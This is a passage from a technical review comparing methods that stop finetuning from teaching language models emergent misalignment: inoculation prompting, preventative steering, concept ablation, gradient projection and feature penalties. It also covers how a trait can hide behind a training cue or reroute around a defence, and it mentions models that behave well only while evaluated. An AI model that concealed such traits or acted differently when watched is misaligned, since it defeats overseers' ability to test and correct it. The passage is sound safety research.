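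Grant and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the training recipe. When they trained the model on its own Spanish answers, converted to capitals, the Spanish prompt blocked both habits, and only 3% of the learning of capitals remained. With Spanish translations of ordinary answers, 35% remained. This rose to 92% when they computed the loss only on the assistant's replies, and to 98% when they adopted Tan and colleagues' full recipe. Even that recipe was selective in only one direction, since a prompt about capitals still lowered the Spanish score from 99.3 to 21.5. Inoculation can therefore be selective, but developers cannot assume it will be without testing their particular data and recipe.

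### Comparison with penalties on change

A simpler way to limit unwanted learning is to penalise the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared steering and inoculation with two such penalties. One uses the same KL divergence as SafeGrad's safety loss, but computes it on the finetuning data:

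L = L_task + λ D_KL

The other adds the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer. A fifth method mixes in 5% of ordinary instruction data, choosing examples that deliberately misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does.

They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful material: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The table gives averages over the four. The last column shows how often the model still gave harmful answers in the domain it was trained on, which here measures whether it learned what the data directly teach.

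| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Selected ordinary data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

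Steering gave the best protection on general questions and kept the answers mostly coherent, but it interfered with the narrow task in three of the four domains. The rate of harmful legal answers fell from 22.7% to 3.9%, while the rate of insecure code hardly changed. Selected ordinary data protected almost as well without interfering with the narrow task, so Kaczér and colleagues recommend it, though it left more answers incoherent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small gap between the two methods is only weak evidence that steering protects better.

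The KL penalty discourages any large change, harmful or not. On arithmetic problems in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings, accuracy reached 30% to 38% with undefended finetuning and 32% to 39% with steering, but never rose above 1% with the KL penalty. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, neither method hurt performance. Steering is more targeted than a general penalty, as long as the steering direction has little to do with the task.

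Inoculation did much worse here than in Grant and colleagues' experiments, even though Kaczér and colleagues used one fixed prompt telling the model to be an evil, malicious assistant. The difference may come from the data. Qwen itself wrote Grant and colleagues' evil answers under evil-inducing prompts, so an instruction to be evil predicts those answers well, but it predicts subtly wrong advice poorly. Kaczér and colleagues found that the prompt worked better in a 32-billion-parameter model.

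The ranking reversed in reinforcement learning, where an inoculation prompt worked better than steering. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 66.3% of school maths problems before training and 90.7% after ordinary training. With the evil vector at strength 1, it solved 66.0% after training, no better than before, and at strength 5 it solved only 38.3%. With an inoculation prompt instead, it solved 91.0%. Steering may have failed because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training answers, and a steered model may write too few good ones to learn from.

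### The missing-cue objection

These methods may not prevent the model from learning the trait. A model that always sees a particular prompt or vector during finetuning might learn to be evil only when that cue is present. Removing the cue would then hide the trait, and a similar cue in a later conversation could bring it back.

Riché and Warncke (*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, 2026) argue that this accounts for part of inoculation's apparent success. They call the effect conditionalization and point out that any fixed prompt can cause it, even one that doesn't mention the trait. To measure it, they repeated seven published set-ups with irrelevant prompts, such as the statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. In five of the seven, irrelevant prompts significantly suppressed some of the traits. For insecure code, one such prompt clearly reduced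 emergent misalignment. In the Spanish and capitals set-up, irrelevant prompts suppressed neither habit, and the remaining set-up was inconclusive.

Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with up to thousands of rephrasings, so that no exact wording could serve as a cue. The model then usually learned more of the wanted habit, but in most cases it learned more of the unwanted one too, and for insecure code the protection disappeared. This fits Grant and colleagues' finding that larger prompt banks protect less. The cause is still unclear, because varying the wording makes the prompt both a weaker cue and a less consistent source of the trait.

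They do not claim that conditionalization is the full explanation. They think that when inoculation works well, it mainly acts on the unwanted trait. Each of their results comes from a single random seed.

Grant and colleagues' controls support this more limited reading, because an arbitrary cue was not enough to keep models from learning the trait. Models trained on the evil data with random sentences kept 97% of the undefended model's evil score, and those trained with neutral instructions kept 95%. Models trained with prompts about sycophancy kept 66% on average, with scores from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the prompt. For steering, a random vector of the same length as the evil vector left 98% of the score, and a sycophancy vector left 95%. Irrelevant prompts may have had more effect in Riché and Warncke's experiments because emergent misalignment is an indirect effect of the training data,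 and such effects could be easier to confine to one context than a trait that every example displays.

The models' behaviour still depends on the system prompt, though. Grant and colleagues normally tested their models with the neutral system prompt used in training. When they switched to Qwen's default system prompt, the steered model's evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 and the inoculated model's from 31.6 to 1.2, while the undefended model's fell by only 6.7 points. So most of the evil behaviour that remained after either defence appeared only with the training prompt. A developer who tested such a model with a different system prompt would conclude that the defence had worked almost perfectly.

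A more direct test is to restore the inoculation prompt during testing. If the model has simply made the trait conditional on that prompt, the trait should return in full. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that, in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3%. Prompts that asked for the trait protected better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during testing.

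The objection is weaker for steering than for prompting, for two more reasons. First, steering removed most of an existing trait, which would have stayed in place if the model had merely linked new lessons to the vector. Second, the vector is added at the output of block 20, so the first 20 blocks compute the same thing with or without it. Only the last eight blocks could make the trait conditional on the vector, whereas any block could make it conditional on a prompt.

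## Ablating a concept, and the same direction edited in different places

Preventative steering adds an unwanted trait to the activations during finetuning. Concept ablation finetuning (CAFT) deletes the trait from the activations, but only during finetuning. This seems like the opposite approach, yet both methods can keep a model from learning the trait. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAFT made one model 18 times less misaligned after training on insecure code, and that the model still learned to write such code.

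Deleting a direction from the activations also deletes the gradient along it, so CAFT edits both the forward pass and the gradient. In a follow-up test on two models, most of the effect came from the forward-pass edit in one and from the gradient edit in the other. Researchers have also blocked the same directions in the gradients, in the activations during training, and in the activations after training, with conflicting results about which works best.

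### How CAFT finds and deletes a concept

CAFT usually starts from a model that has already been finetuned normally. The researchers run the original and finetuned models on text from the training data or from the finetuned model's answers to generic chat prompts. They subtract the original model's activations from the finetuned model's at each token, then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. Nobody needs to have seen the model misbehave or to know which questions would make it do so.

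PCA directions come without labels, so a person reads the passages with the highest and lowest projections onto each one and decides whether it represents something the model shouldn't use for the task. The alternative is to take features from a sparse autoencoder, sort them by several measures, and read the passages that most activate the top ones. For insecure code, some of the chosen directions responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets.

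At a given layer, let the columns of a matrix Q be the chosen directions, adjusted so that they are perpendicular and have length 1. During finetuning, CAFT replaces the layer's activations with

h′ = h − QQᵀh

The later layers compute from h′, so the model has to predict the training text without the concept. In the backward pass, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by the transpose of the same matrix. Because that matrix is symmetric, the result is

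∂L/∂h = (I − QQᵀ) ∂L/∂h′

Nadaf uses the same operation and points out that it prevents any learning signal from reaching the earlier layers through the deleted directions. In the model with two activation numbers, where v = (1, 0) represents the trait, the operation changes an activation of (2, 1) to (0, 1) and a negative gradient of (0.3, 0.4) to (0, 0.4). Removal would change only the gradient.

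One weakness of removal is that later layers can still learn to respond more strongly to v, because their input contains it. CAFT's extra change sets that part of the input to zero, so under plain gradient descent the weights that read it don't change along v. This holds only until a later block writes v back into the residual stream. Nadaf ablates at three of his model's 48 layers, so many blocks in between could write it back.

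When finetuning ends, the component along v returns. It had no effect on the loss at the ablated layer during finetuning, so training did not directly raise or lower it, though it may have drifted as a side effect of other changes.

Projecting out a direction also doesn't necessarily erase the concept. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026) found that in vision models, information about a projected-out concept can survive in the covariance of the activations, meaning how they spread and vary together. Suppose that, on some remaining axis, examples with the concept lie at −2 and 2 and examples without it lie at −1 and 1. Both groups average zero and no single threshold separates them, but squaring the values gives 4 for examples with the concept and 1 for those without it. A network with nonlinear layers could in principle use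 that difference.

### Insecure code and false cues

kh4dien and colleagues tested CAFT on insecure code with two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. With PCA directions, misalignment fell 18-fold in Qwen and sixfold in Mistral. Directions from sparse autoencoders also reduced it, but less.

To check whether ablation simply makes the model learn less, the researchers trained ordinary models on fewer insecure-code examples. Among models that wrote vulnerable code equally often, the CAFT models were much less misaligned. Directions chosen by a person also worked better than random or top-ranked ones, so reading the passages provided useful information that the automatic ranking missed.

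Their other experiments used multiple-choice tasks with a false cue in every training example. In one, the model had to complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, which in training always matched a gender stereotype about a profession. In the other, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, such as sports and grammar, and the model had to learn which one to ignore. The test data reversed the cue, so a model that relied on it would do worse than guessing.

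Ordinary finetuning failed on the pronoun task and on most pairs of topics. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and sparse autoencoders worked better than PCA on these tasks. CAFT failed on one pair that combined subject–verb agreement with pronouns, because the researchers could not find separate directions for the two closely related ideas.

These tasks show that CAFT depends on a person to label the directions, because nothing in the data distinguishes a cue from the task when the cue is right in 100% of the examples. GRASP instead relies on the unwanted pattern being the largest.

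### Is it the activations or the gradients?

CAFT sets the component along each direction to zero, but zero has no special meaning in the residual stream. Chen and colleagues raised a doubt about this, which a reader developed in the comments under *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. If a model's normal activation along a misalignment direction is negative, setting it to zero raises it. CAFT would then steer the model toward misalignment during training, and might work for the same reason as preventative steering.

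The shift could be large. If the averages Grant and colleagues measured along the evil vector are plain projections, setting the component to zero would move it almost four times as far toward evil as undefended finetuning on evil data did.

If the normal activation is positive, ablation instead steers away from the trait, which could backfire. In the two-route model, steering by ε = −1 leaves the model to supply a trait level of 2 instead of 1. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) observed something similar in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. When they finetuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from a misaligned-persona direction, its rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering with random directions of matched size did not raise the rate.

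One of the CAFT researchers replied with a test that separates the two effects. With the stop-gradient from gradient routing, the three versions are:

Full CAFT: h′ = h − QQᵀh

Activations only: h′ = h − stop(QQᵀh)

Gradients only: h′ = h − QQᵀh + stop(QQᵀh)

The activations-only version makes the same predictions as full CAFT but lets the whole gradient through. In the gradients-only version, the two added terms cancel in the forward pass, so it is the same as removal with CAFT's directions. The researcher ran both versions on Qwen and Mistral with the PCA directions. It is unclear from the written replies which model gave which result, so the table labels the models A and B.

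| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Full CAFT | Reduces misalignment | Reduces misalignment |
| Activations only | Slightly weaker than full CAFT | No reduction |
| Gradients only | Does not work | Most of the full effect |

Model A fits the reader's suspicion, but Model B does not. Model B is also an exception to the earlier finding that removal fails to prevent a trait.

The reader predicted that ablation steers toward misalignment in model A but not in model B. To test this, the researcher averaged the projection onto CAFT's directions over the training data and steered with that constant vector during finetuning. Subtracting the vector, as ablation does on average, worked to prevent misalignment in model A, while adding it worked in model B. So the forward-pass edit probably pushes model A toward misalignment and model B away from it, and in model B the gradient edit prevents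 the trait despite that push.

This is only part of the explanation, because the steering vector had to be three to five times the average projection to come close to CAFT's full effect. Ablation moves the average by only that projection, yet the activations-only version nearly matched full CAFT in model A. This may be because ablation also makes the component identical at every token, so later layers lose any information its variation carried. A constant steering vector preserves that variation.

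Editing the gradients alone worked in only one model, and the reason is less clear. The researcher suggests that model A's later layers could still learn to respond more strongly to the blocked directions, or that model A could use other misaligned directions, while model B perhaps had no others that were easy to learn. Gradient editing also requires directions that finetuning would otherwise change, whereas preventative steering can use any vector with a similar effect on behaviour. This could help explain why removal failed for Grant and colleagues, whose evil vector came from contrasting prompts. But removal also failed in model A, whose directions did come from the changes that finetuning had made.

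All of this comes from forum comments rather than a paper, and from only two models, so it is best treated as a lead. A cleaner experiment would set the component to its average value instead of zero:

h′ = h − QQᵀ(h − h̄)

This blocks the same gradients and removes the same variation between tokens, but does not shift the average. If it protected model A much less than ordinary CAFT does, CAFT's success there would probably be due to accidental steering. The discussion does not include this experiment.

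### One direction in three places

The CAFT variants separate two effects of one operation. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues ask the more practical question of where a developer should block a direction found in a first finetuning run. They compare GRASP, which blocks it in the weight gradient, with ablating it from the activations, either during a new finetuning run or while the undefended model answers. The table gives the results for the two smaller models, trained on bad medical advice and on right-leaning financial posts.

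| Where the direction is blocked | Misaligned answers | Medical task score | Political drift | Financial task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (undefended) | 2.5% | 2.28 | +0.137 | 0.77 |
| Weight gradient (GRASP) | 0.6% | 2.28 | +0.061 | 0.99 |
| Activations during training | 1.1% | 2.85 | +0.123 | 0.87 |
| Activations after training | 0.3% | 1.18 | +0.080 | 0.82 |

Ablation after training produced the fewest misaligned answers on general questions, but the model refused to answer 65 times out of 800, compared with 10 for GRASP. It also engaged with only 33% of the medical prompts, and its task score on those was about half the undefended model's. The edit suppressed both the unwanted persona and the behaviour that finetuning was supposed to teach.

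The choice between GRASP and ablation during training is less clear on medical advice. The rates of 0.6% and 1.1% correspond to about 5 and 9 answers, a difference that could easily be chance. Ablation during training also had a higher task score than both GRASP and undefended finetuning.

The evidence for GRASP is stronger on political drift, where ablation during training prevented only a tenth of the effect. Each average comes from 600 continuations, so its standard error is at most about 0.02 if the continuations are independent. The gap between GRASP and ablation during training is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between GRASP and ablation after training could be.

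The comparison is only partly matched. GRASP blocks a pair of reading and writing directions in each of 196 matrices, while the ablations use only a writing direction and apply it at 10 of the 28 layers. The researchers used labelled examples to help choose those 10 layers. GRASP might do better because it edits gradients, or because it covers more of the network and blocks something more specific.

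For insecure code, the paper sets GRASP beside CAFT's published results:

| Method | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with sparse autoencoders | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, two epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Only coherent answers count as misaligned in these figures. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues conclude that GRASP beats both versions of CAFT on both measures. That is true after three epochs, but after two, CAFT with sparse autoencoders has a slightly higher task score. The CAFT figures also come from the earlier paper's own training runs, which may have started from a different level of misalignment. An 18-fold reduction that ends at 0.5% must have begun near 9%, over twice the 4.0% of the undefended model in the table. Drake and Eberstadt put the reduction for the same model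 at roughly tenfold, which would imply a starting level of about 5%. So the table doesn't show that the gradient is the better place to intervene.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Nadaf's results suggest the opposite. He took his persona directions from the model before finetuning, with at most four at each of three layers. Ablating them during finetuning on reckless financial advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas ablating random directions left it at 27.5%. Ablating them only after finetuning, while the model answered, removed 36% of the misalignment, which would leave a rate of about 18%. As reported earlier, blocking them in the weight gradient changed nothing.

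Training-time ablation was the best method in Nadaf's experiments but reduced drift the least in Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' political experiment. Nadaf's comparison isn't fully matched either, because he trained adapters on seven kinds of matrix in the ablation runs and only two in the gradient runs. He therefore compares each set of runs with its own control.

One explanation is that a direction works best where researchers found it. Nadaf took his directions from activations, and they worked there but not in the weight gradient. GRASP takes its directions from weight changes, and they worked better in the weight gradient than in activations during training. A model may express a trait along one set of directions while finetuning teaches the trait through changes along another. Nadaf describes his results similarly.

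But a result from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues does not fit. They also took a direction from labelled differences in activations, and projected it out of the weight gradient during training on insecure code. Only 0.6% of answers were misaligned after one epoch, and 3.3% after two. The first figure may be low partly because the model had learned so little by then, since it wrote vulnerable code only 78.8% of the time. The paper gives no result for one epoch without the projection to compare against. Applying both kinds of direction in both places, with the same layers and adapters, would settle the question.

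Nadaf also edited a fourth place, the weights of models that were already misaligned. Subtracting the persona component from the finetuning update did not selectively reduce misalignment, which is unsurprising because that component made up only 0.3% of the update. In another test, he edited the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they no longer wrote along the persona directions. When he then added the persona direction back to the activations, misalignment reappeared at the same steering strength as in the unedited model. His edits overlapped little with the directions in which finetuning had changed the weights, so these results don't rule out that a better-aimed edit after training could work.

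### What each edit costs

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that ablation deletes a concept the model may need. This is right for ablation after training, which applies to every request, including legitimate ones. It is less accurate for CAFT, which prevents the model from using the concept to learn the task but leaves the original weights in place and restores the full activations after finetuning.

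That suits tasks the model can learn without the concept, such as choosing a pronoun by grammar, but it is a poor choice when the concept is part of the task. A model learning to spot malicious code, for example, needs to recognise malice in its training examples. GRASP does not change the forward pass, so the concept remains available throughout training.

Nadaf's experiment may show what happens when this goes wrong. Ablating the persona during training cut the rate at which the model gave the reckless financial advice in the data from 90% to zero. But he measured this rate on the same alignment scale as the misalignment, so any edit that makes all answers more aligned would also lower it. The result therefore cannot show whether the model lost the ability to play a reckless adviser or only the tendency to do so.

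When the model should keep a concept but not base its decisions on it, a penalty may be a better tool than ablation. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications. It may represent an applicant's gender, but its decision should not depend on it. They split the network at one layer and measure how much the output responds when the activation z changes along the concept's direction v. They call this response ν(z, v), and add its average square to the ordinary loss R:

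L = R + λ E[ν(z, v)²]

The penalty is small if the output ignores the concept, however strongly the activations represent it. Fel and colleagues used this approach to reduce sycophancy in language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters without changing the preference data. Afterwards, a newly fitted linear probe (a simple classifier that detects a concept from activations) could still detect the concept. They also tested the approach on bird photographs whose backgrounds always matched the type of bird during training. The finetuned model reached the highest attainable accuracy even on the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

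All these methods need a direction, but they differ in when and how the developer finds it. GRASP and the PCA version of CAFT require a first finetuning run on the same data. Nadaf's directions don't, but the developer has to know which trait to look for. CAFT also takes human labour, because automated labelling of directions is not yet as good as a person's judgement, according to kh4dien and colleagues. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) lists the need for a separate sparse autoencoder for each model as another obstacle. The PCA version doesn't need one, and it worked better than the sparse autoencoder version on insecure code.

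Developers who can write examples of the behaviour they want may not need these methods. kh4dien and colleagues expect such examples to work better than CAFT against emergent misalignment. They intend CAFT for failures that developers can't see in tests, such as a model that behaves well only while someone is evaluating it.

Commenters on the post also speculate about when to choose CAFT over preventative steering. Steering seems better when the original model can already turn the direction into bad behaviour, as in emergent misalignment. CAFT's ablation seems more natural when the aim is to stop the model from using some information at all, such as a false cue, because it blocks both ends of the axis. No experiment has compared the two methods on both kinds of problem.

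GRASP and CAFT add no computation when the finished model runs. Ablation after training requires an extra projection at each chosen layer for every token, and the protection disappears if someone runs the weights without it. But it needs no new finetuning run, so a developer who discovers a trait after release can apply it to the existing model and adjust or withdraw it later. Its effect on an established trait varies a good deal. Drake and Eberstadt lowered one model's misalignment rate from 21% to 10% by ablating its persona direction, a somewhat larger proportional reduction than Nadaf achieved.

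## Whether training finds another way to learn the trait

A developer who edits gradients chooses in advance which directions to block, and the standard objection is that training will then build the trait along the directions left open. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) reports something very similar. Its penalty held 20 misalignment features near their original levels for two epochs, yet the finetuned model still gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time. GRASP, however, showed no such failure on insecure code in runs of up to three epochs. Rerouting is therefore a risk, but it doesn't always happen within an ordinary finetuning run.

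### The argument for rerouting

The objection has four steps:

1. A model with the trait predicts the training data better, so gradient descent strengthens the trait.
2. A large network can produce the same trait in many ways.
3. Blocking one of these ways doesn't change the loss, so the trait would still improve the model's predictions.
4. With enough training, the model therefore acquires the trait in a way that isn't blocked.

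There is good evidence that a network can produce the same trait in more than one way. The two nearly perpendicular vectors that produced much the same misaligned behaviour are one example. But training won't necessarily find another way when one is blocked. Gradient descent takes small steps that lower the loss, so it may never reach a solution that the network could represent, or may approach it so slowly that finetuning ends first.

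The claim that the data favour the trait is also weaker for emergent misalignment than for openly evil data. When every training answer is malicious, a model has to produce malice in that setting to predict the answers well. The insecure-code data contain no malicious answers to general questions, so a model could fit them either by becoming malicious in general or by learning only to write insecure code.

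The two-route model can include this narrow solution as a third route. Suppose the watched direction has a learning rate of 1, the other route to the trait has 0.1, and the narrow solution has 0.4. All three reduce the same error, so each contributes in proportion to its rate. Without a defence, the two trait routes supply 73% of the change needed to fit the data. If the developer blocks the watched direction, the trait's share falls to 20%, and further training doesn't raise it because no error remains. If the narrow solution's rate were 0.05 instead, blocking would lower the trait's share only from 96% to 67%.

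On this picture, blocking works when the narrow solution is easier to learn than the remaining ways to learn the trait. But Soligo and colleagues argue that the general solution has lower loss. If they are right, training would still put some pressure on the model to learn the trait even after it has learned the narrow task, and a longer run could bring the trait back.

### The rule against fighting backpropagation

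The best-known statement of the objection comes from Tom McGrath, chief scientist of Goodfire. The company sells tools and services for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), McGrath set out a programme for controlling what models learn.

His example is a model trained on maths problems solved in pirate speech. It gets better at maths and also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. A developer who wants only the maths would like to see both lessons in the gradient and choose between them.

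To separate them, McGrath uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. Let dₖ be the direction of feature k, zₖₜ its activation at token t, and gₜ the negative activation gradient at that token. Over a text of T tokens, the feature's score is

aₖ = (1/T) Σₜ zₖₜ (dₖ · gₜ)

With this sign convention, a positive score means a descent step would tend to strengthen the feature where the text already activates it. Suppose a pirate feature has activation 2 at one token, where the gradient's component along the feature is 0.3, and activation 0 at another, where the component is 0.5. Its score is (2 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.3.

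In McGrath's example, incidental features also scored highly, including one for encouraging language and one for transitional phrases beginning with "So". He imagines having a language model read the labels of such features during training and decide which changes to accept, based on a written set of principles.

Because scores are weighted by activation, a feature that is inactive on the training text scores zero, however strongly the gradient pushes toward it. This matters for rerouting because the method can miss a feature that training is about to bring into use. McGrath calls this way of reading gradients "somewhat hacky".

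Choosing which features to control is easier than controlling them. McGrath says that projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails because the model learns pirate speech by another route. He treats this as an example of a general rule that interventions should not fight backpropagation. A good method should change what reduces the training loss, rather than block a change that would still reduce it.

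The essay gives no data for the claim that projection fails. It says other algorithms can select lessons successfully, but doesn't describe them. In a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Don't Fight Backprop*, McGrath cited commercial and safety reasons for holding back details. Goodfire also has a financial interest in the conclusion that simple projection fails and better methods exist, since its contracts start in the seven figures. The claim may well be right, but the essay alone is weak evidence for it.

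Grant and colleagues supply some of the missing data, though not independently, because McGrath is one of the paper's four authors. Their removal experiment left the evil score unchanged. McGrath's explanation in the interview was that a model whose gradient is projected halfway through the network will learn the behaviour in later layers. The experiment casts doubt on this because it applied the edit at every layer, although later layers could still have learned to respond more strongly to the evil direction.

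The rule is hard to apply before seeing the results. McGrath names CAFT and gradient routing among the methods that inspired him, even though both block gradients. He and his colleagues give preventative steering and inoculation prompting as examples of methods that follow the rule, but the two affect training differently. Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompts lower the loss on data that expresses the trait, which fits the idea that the prompt already supplies the trait and leaves training less to correct. Steering can raise the loss at the strengths that protect the model.

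The rule would be more useful if it were based on whether the model can still reduce its error by acquiring the trait. Removing the trait from the gradient leaves that error in place, while a suitable prompt or steering vector shrinks the error or makes acquiring the trait increase it. A developer can check this before training by adding a little more of the trait and measuring how the loss changes.

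The two methods also differ over a long run. Grant and colleagues tested checkpoints every 50 steps over three epochs of training on the heavy evil data. With steering, the evil score jumped early and then stayed level, with no sign that the trait was slowly returning, while with prompting it rose gradually, so more training might have raised it further.

### A labelled direction and GRASP over longer runs

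Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested projection more directly by blocking directions in the weight gradient while training on the insecure-code data for different lengths of time. In one set of runs they blocked the labelled direction they had taken from activations, and in the other they blocked GRASP's pairs.

| Blocked direction | Epochs | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent only | Vulnerable code |
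|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 2 | 59.1% | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Labelled | 1 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled | 2 | 9.8% | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP | 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP | 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With the labelled direction blocked, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 1.0% to 9.8% in the second epoch. Most of these answers were incoherent, so the 9.8% exaggerates how much malice returned. It also makes the defence look better than it was, because after two epochs the projection was still preventing most of the incoherence but very little of the coherent misalignment. Among coherent answers, the misalignment rate was 3.3%, close to the undefended model's 4.0%, a difference of at most a few answers in 800.

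Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to the model finding new directions for the persona. This is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it. The model also learned much more of the task in the second epoch, and AdamW and LoRA could have reintroduced some of the blocked component. A labelled activation direction may also constrain fewer updates, since only two of the seven matrices with adapters in each layer write to the residual stream.

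Weak training is a less likely explanation for GRASP's result. After three epochs, its model wrote vulnerable code almost as often as the model with the labelled direction did after two, and none of its 800 answers to the general questions counted as misaligned. If those answers were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. They came from only eight questions, so the rate on other questions is more uncertain.

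This contradicts the strong form of the objection, that any projection chosen in advance will fail during ordinary finetuning. McGrath's claim that projection will "eventually fail" could still be true, because he gives no time limit and one successful run of three epochs can't rule out a failure after ten.

GRASP may also have succeeded because its pairs covered more of the routes to the persona. If they covered all the fast ones, the narrow solution could have been the easiest one left to learn. The difference between the two kinds of direction would then show that a better choice of direction delays or prevents rerouting, and either outcome is compatible with the general argument.

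Continuing the GRASP run well past the point where the task score stops rising would help separate these possibilities. The researchers could also take the largest pair from each of the GRASP model's own weight changes and add those pairs to the original model. If the resulting model were malicious, the persona would have begun to move to new pairs before it showed in the answers.

### Penalising a feature

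Instead of editing the gradient, a developer can add a term to the loss that makes the trait costly. The simplest penalty is proportional to the activation along the trait direction v:

L′ = L + β (h · v)

The derivative of the extra term with respect to h is βv, so the negative activation gradient changes from g to g − βv. If v has length 1, this adds a constant push of size β away from the trait at every token. For example, if the data push toward the trait by 0.3 and β is 0.5, the net push along v is −0.2.

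The penalty's push, like that of sign-forcing, doesn't weaken as the activation falls. But the penalty leaves the original gradient intact, so the data can still push the activation back up if it falls too far. The activation can settle where the two pushes balance, although the penalty itself doesn't set a stopping point.

A squared penalty does provide a stopping point. Suppose training pushes a feature upward with strength p, and the penalty is λx², where x is how far the feature has risen above its original level. The penalty pushes back with strength 2λx, so the two balance at x = p / (2λ). With p = 0.6 and λ = 3, the feature rises by 0.1, and with λ = 30 it rises by 0.01. The penalty stops acting if the feature returns to its original level.

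Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a one-sided version of this penalty. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on incorrect financial advice until it was misaligned, then used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 to find the features whose average activation had changed most. They steered with each feature to check that it could make the original model misaligned and the finetuned model less misaligned. They ranked the features that passed by how much they could change the model's alignment without making too many answers incoherent, and kept the top 20.

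During a new finetuning run, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text. The penalty compares each feature's activation z with its value z⁰ in the copy:

L_block = E[Σ₊ max(0, z − z⁰)² + Σ₋ max(0, z⁰ − z)²]

The first sum covers features that rise with misalignment, and the second covers features that fall. Neither sum penalizes movement in the harmless direction. The full loss is the ordinary loss plus λL_block.

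The penalty depends on the activation itself, so it counteracts a rise whatever the cause. That includes a rise caused by changes in earlier layers, one of the routes that removal leaves open.

After one epoch of finetuning on bad financial advice, the undefended model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time on held-out general prompts, compared with 0% for the original model. With λ = 1,000 the rate was 21%. With λ = 100,000 it was 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent.

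The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad data. Setting λ to 13,000 reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains. The rate of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models' success at giving the bad advice they had trained on fell by about 4% in relative terms. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report a better balance between safety and task performance than from preventative steering, inoculation prompting, a KL penalty or steering after training.

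Penalising random features gave little or no protection, and penalising features chosen only because they had changed a lot gave partial protection. Reversing some of the penalised directions at random also weakened the protection. The feature-distance penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tried did not reduce misalignment, perhaps because it penalised changes in all directions instead of only those that control the behaviour. It may also have been too weak.

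Protection improved sharply once the set included about 13 features. The last three of these had only a weak effect by themselves, so no single feature seems to be responsible. An edit along one direction is poorly suited to a trait spread over a dozen or more features.

### How misalignment came back

The penalty looked very successful after one epoch, but when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with large values of λ. With λ = 3,000, the model gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time after two epochs. The longer runs used a constant learning rate instead of one that fell to zero, so their first epoch isn't directly comparable with the earlier results.

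The penalty on the 20 features stayed near zero throughout, so those features stayed close to where it was meant to keep them. The model had therefore become misaligned again without slowly overcoming the penalty.

One possible explanation is that the features' meanings changed during training, so the penalty no longer applied to what it was meant to penalize. The autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations well, which is evidence against a large change. A smaller change is still possible, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately even if its features' meanings have changed.

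McGrath suggested another possibility, that later layers learn the trait instead. The penalty is applied at layer 20 and can only affect the weights up to that point, so layers 21 to 32 are free to adapt. In one-epoch runs, freezing those later layers improved the defence, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% without the increase in incoherence that strong penalties otherwise caused. But misalignment still returned in longer runs with the later layers frozen. Adaptation after layer 20 can therefore help a model get around the penalty, but the model can also do so without it.

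They also ran the misaligned model and the original model side by side on the same text. Each time the misaligned model generated a token, they replaced that token's layer 20 activation with the original model's. Misalignment fell to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The cause of the misalignment was therefore already present at layer 20. Because they replaced the whole activation, this test can't identify which features were responsible.

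The researchers ran a new search at layer 20, comparing the misaligned model with the original, and selected 20 candidate features in the same way as before. They scored this set and the first one by how much misalignment the features could induce in the original model plus how much they could remove from the misaligned one. The new set averaged 14%, compared with 24% for the first set. When they penalised both sets in another long run, misalignment stayed lower than when they penalised only the first.

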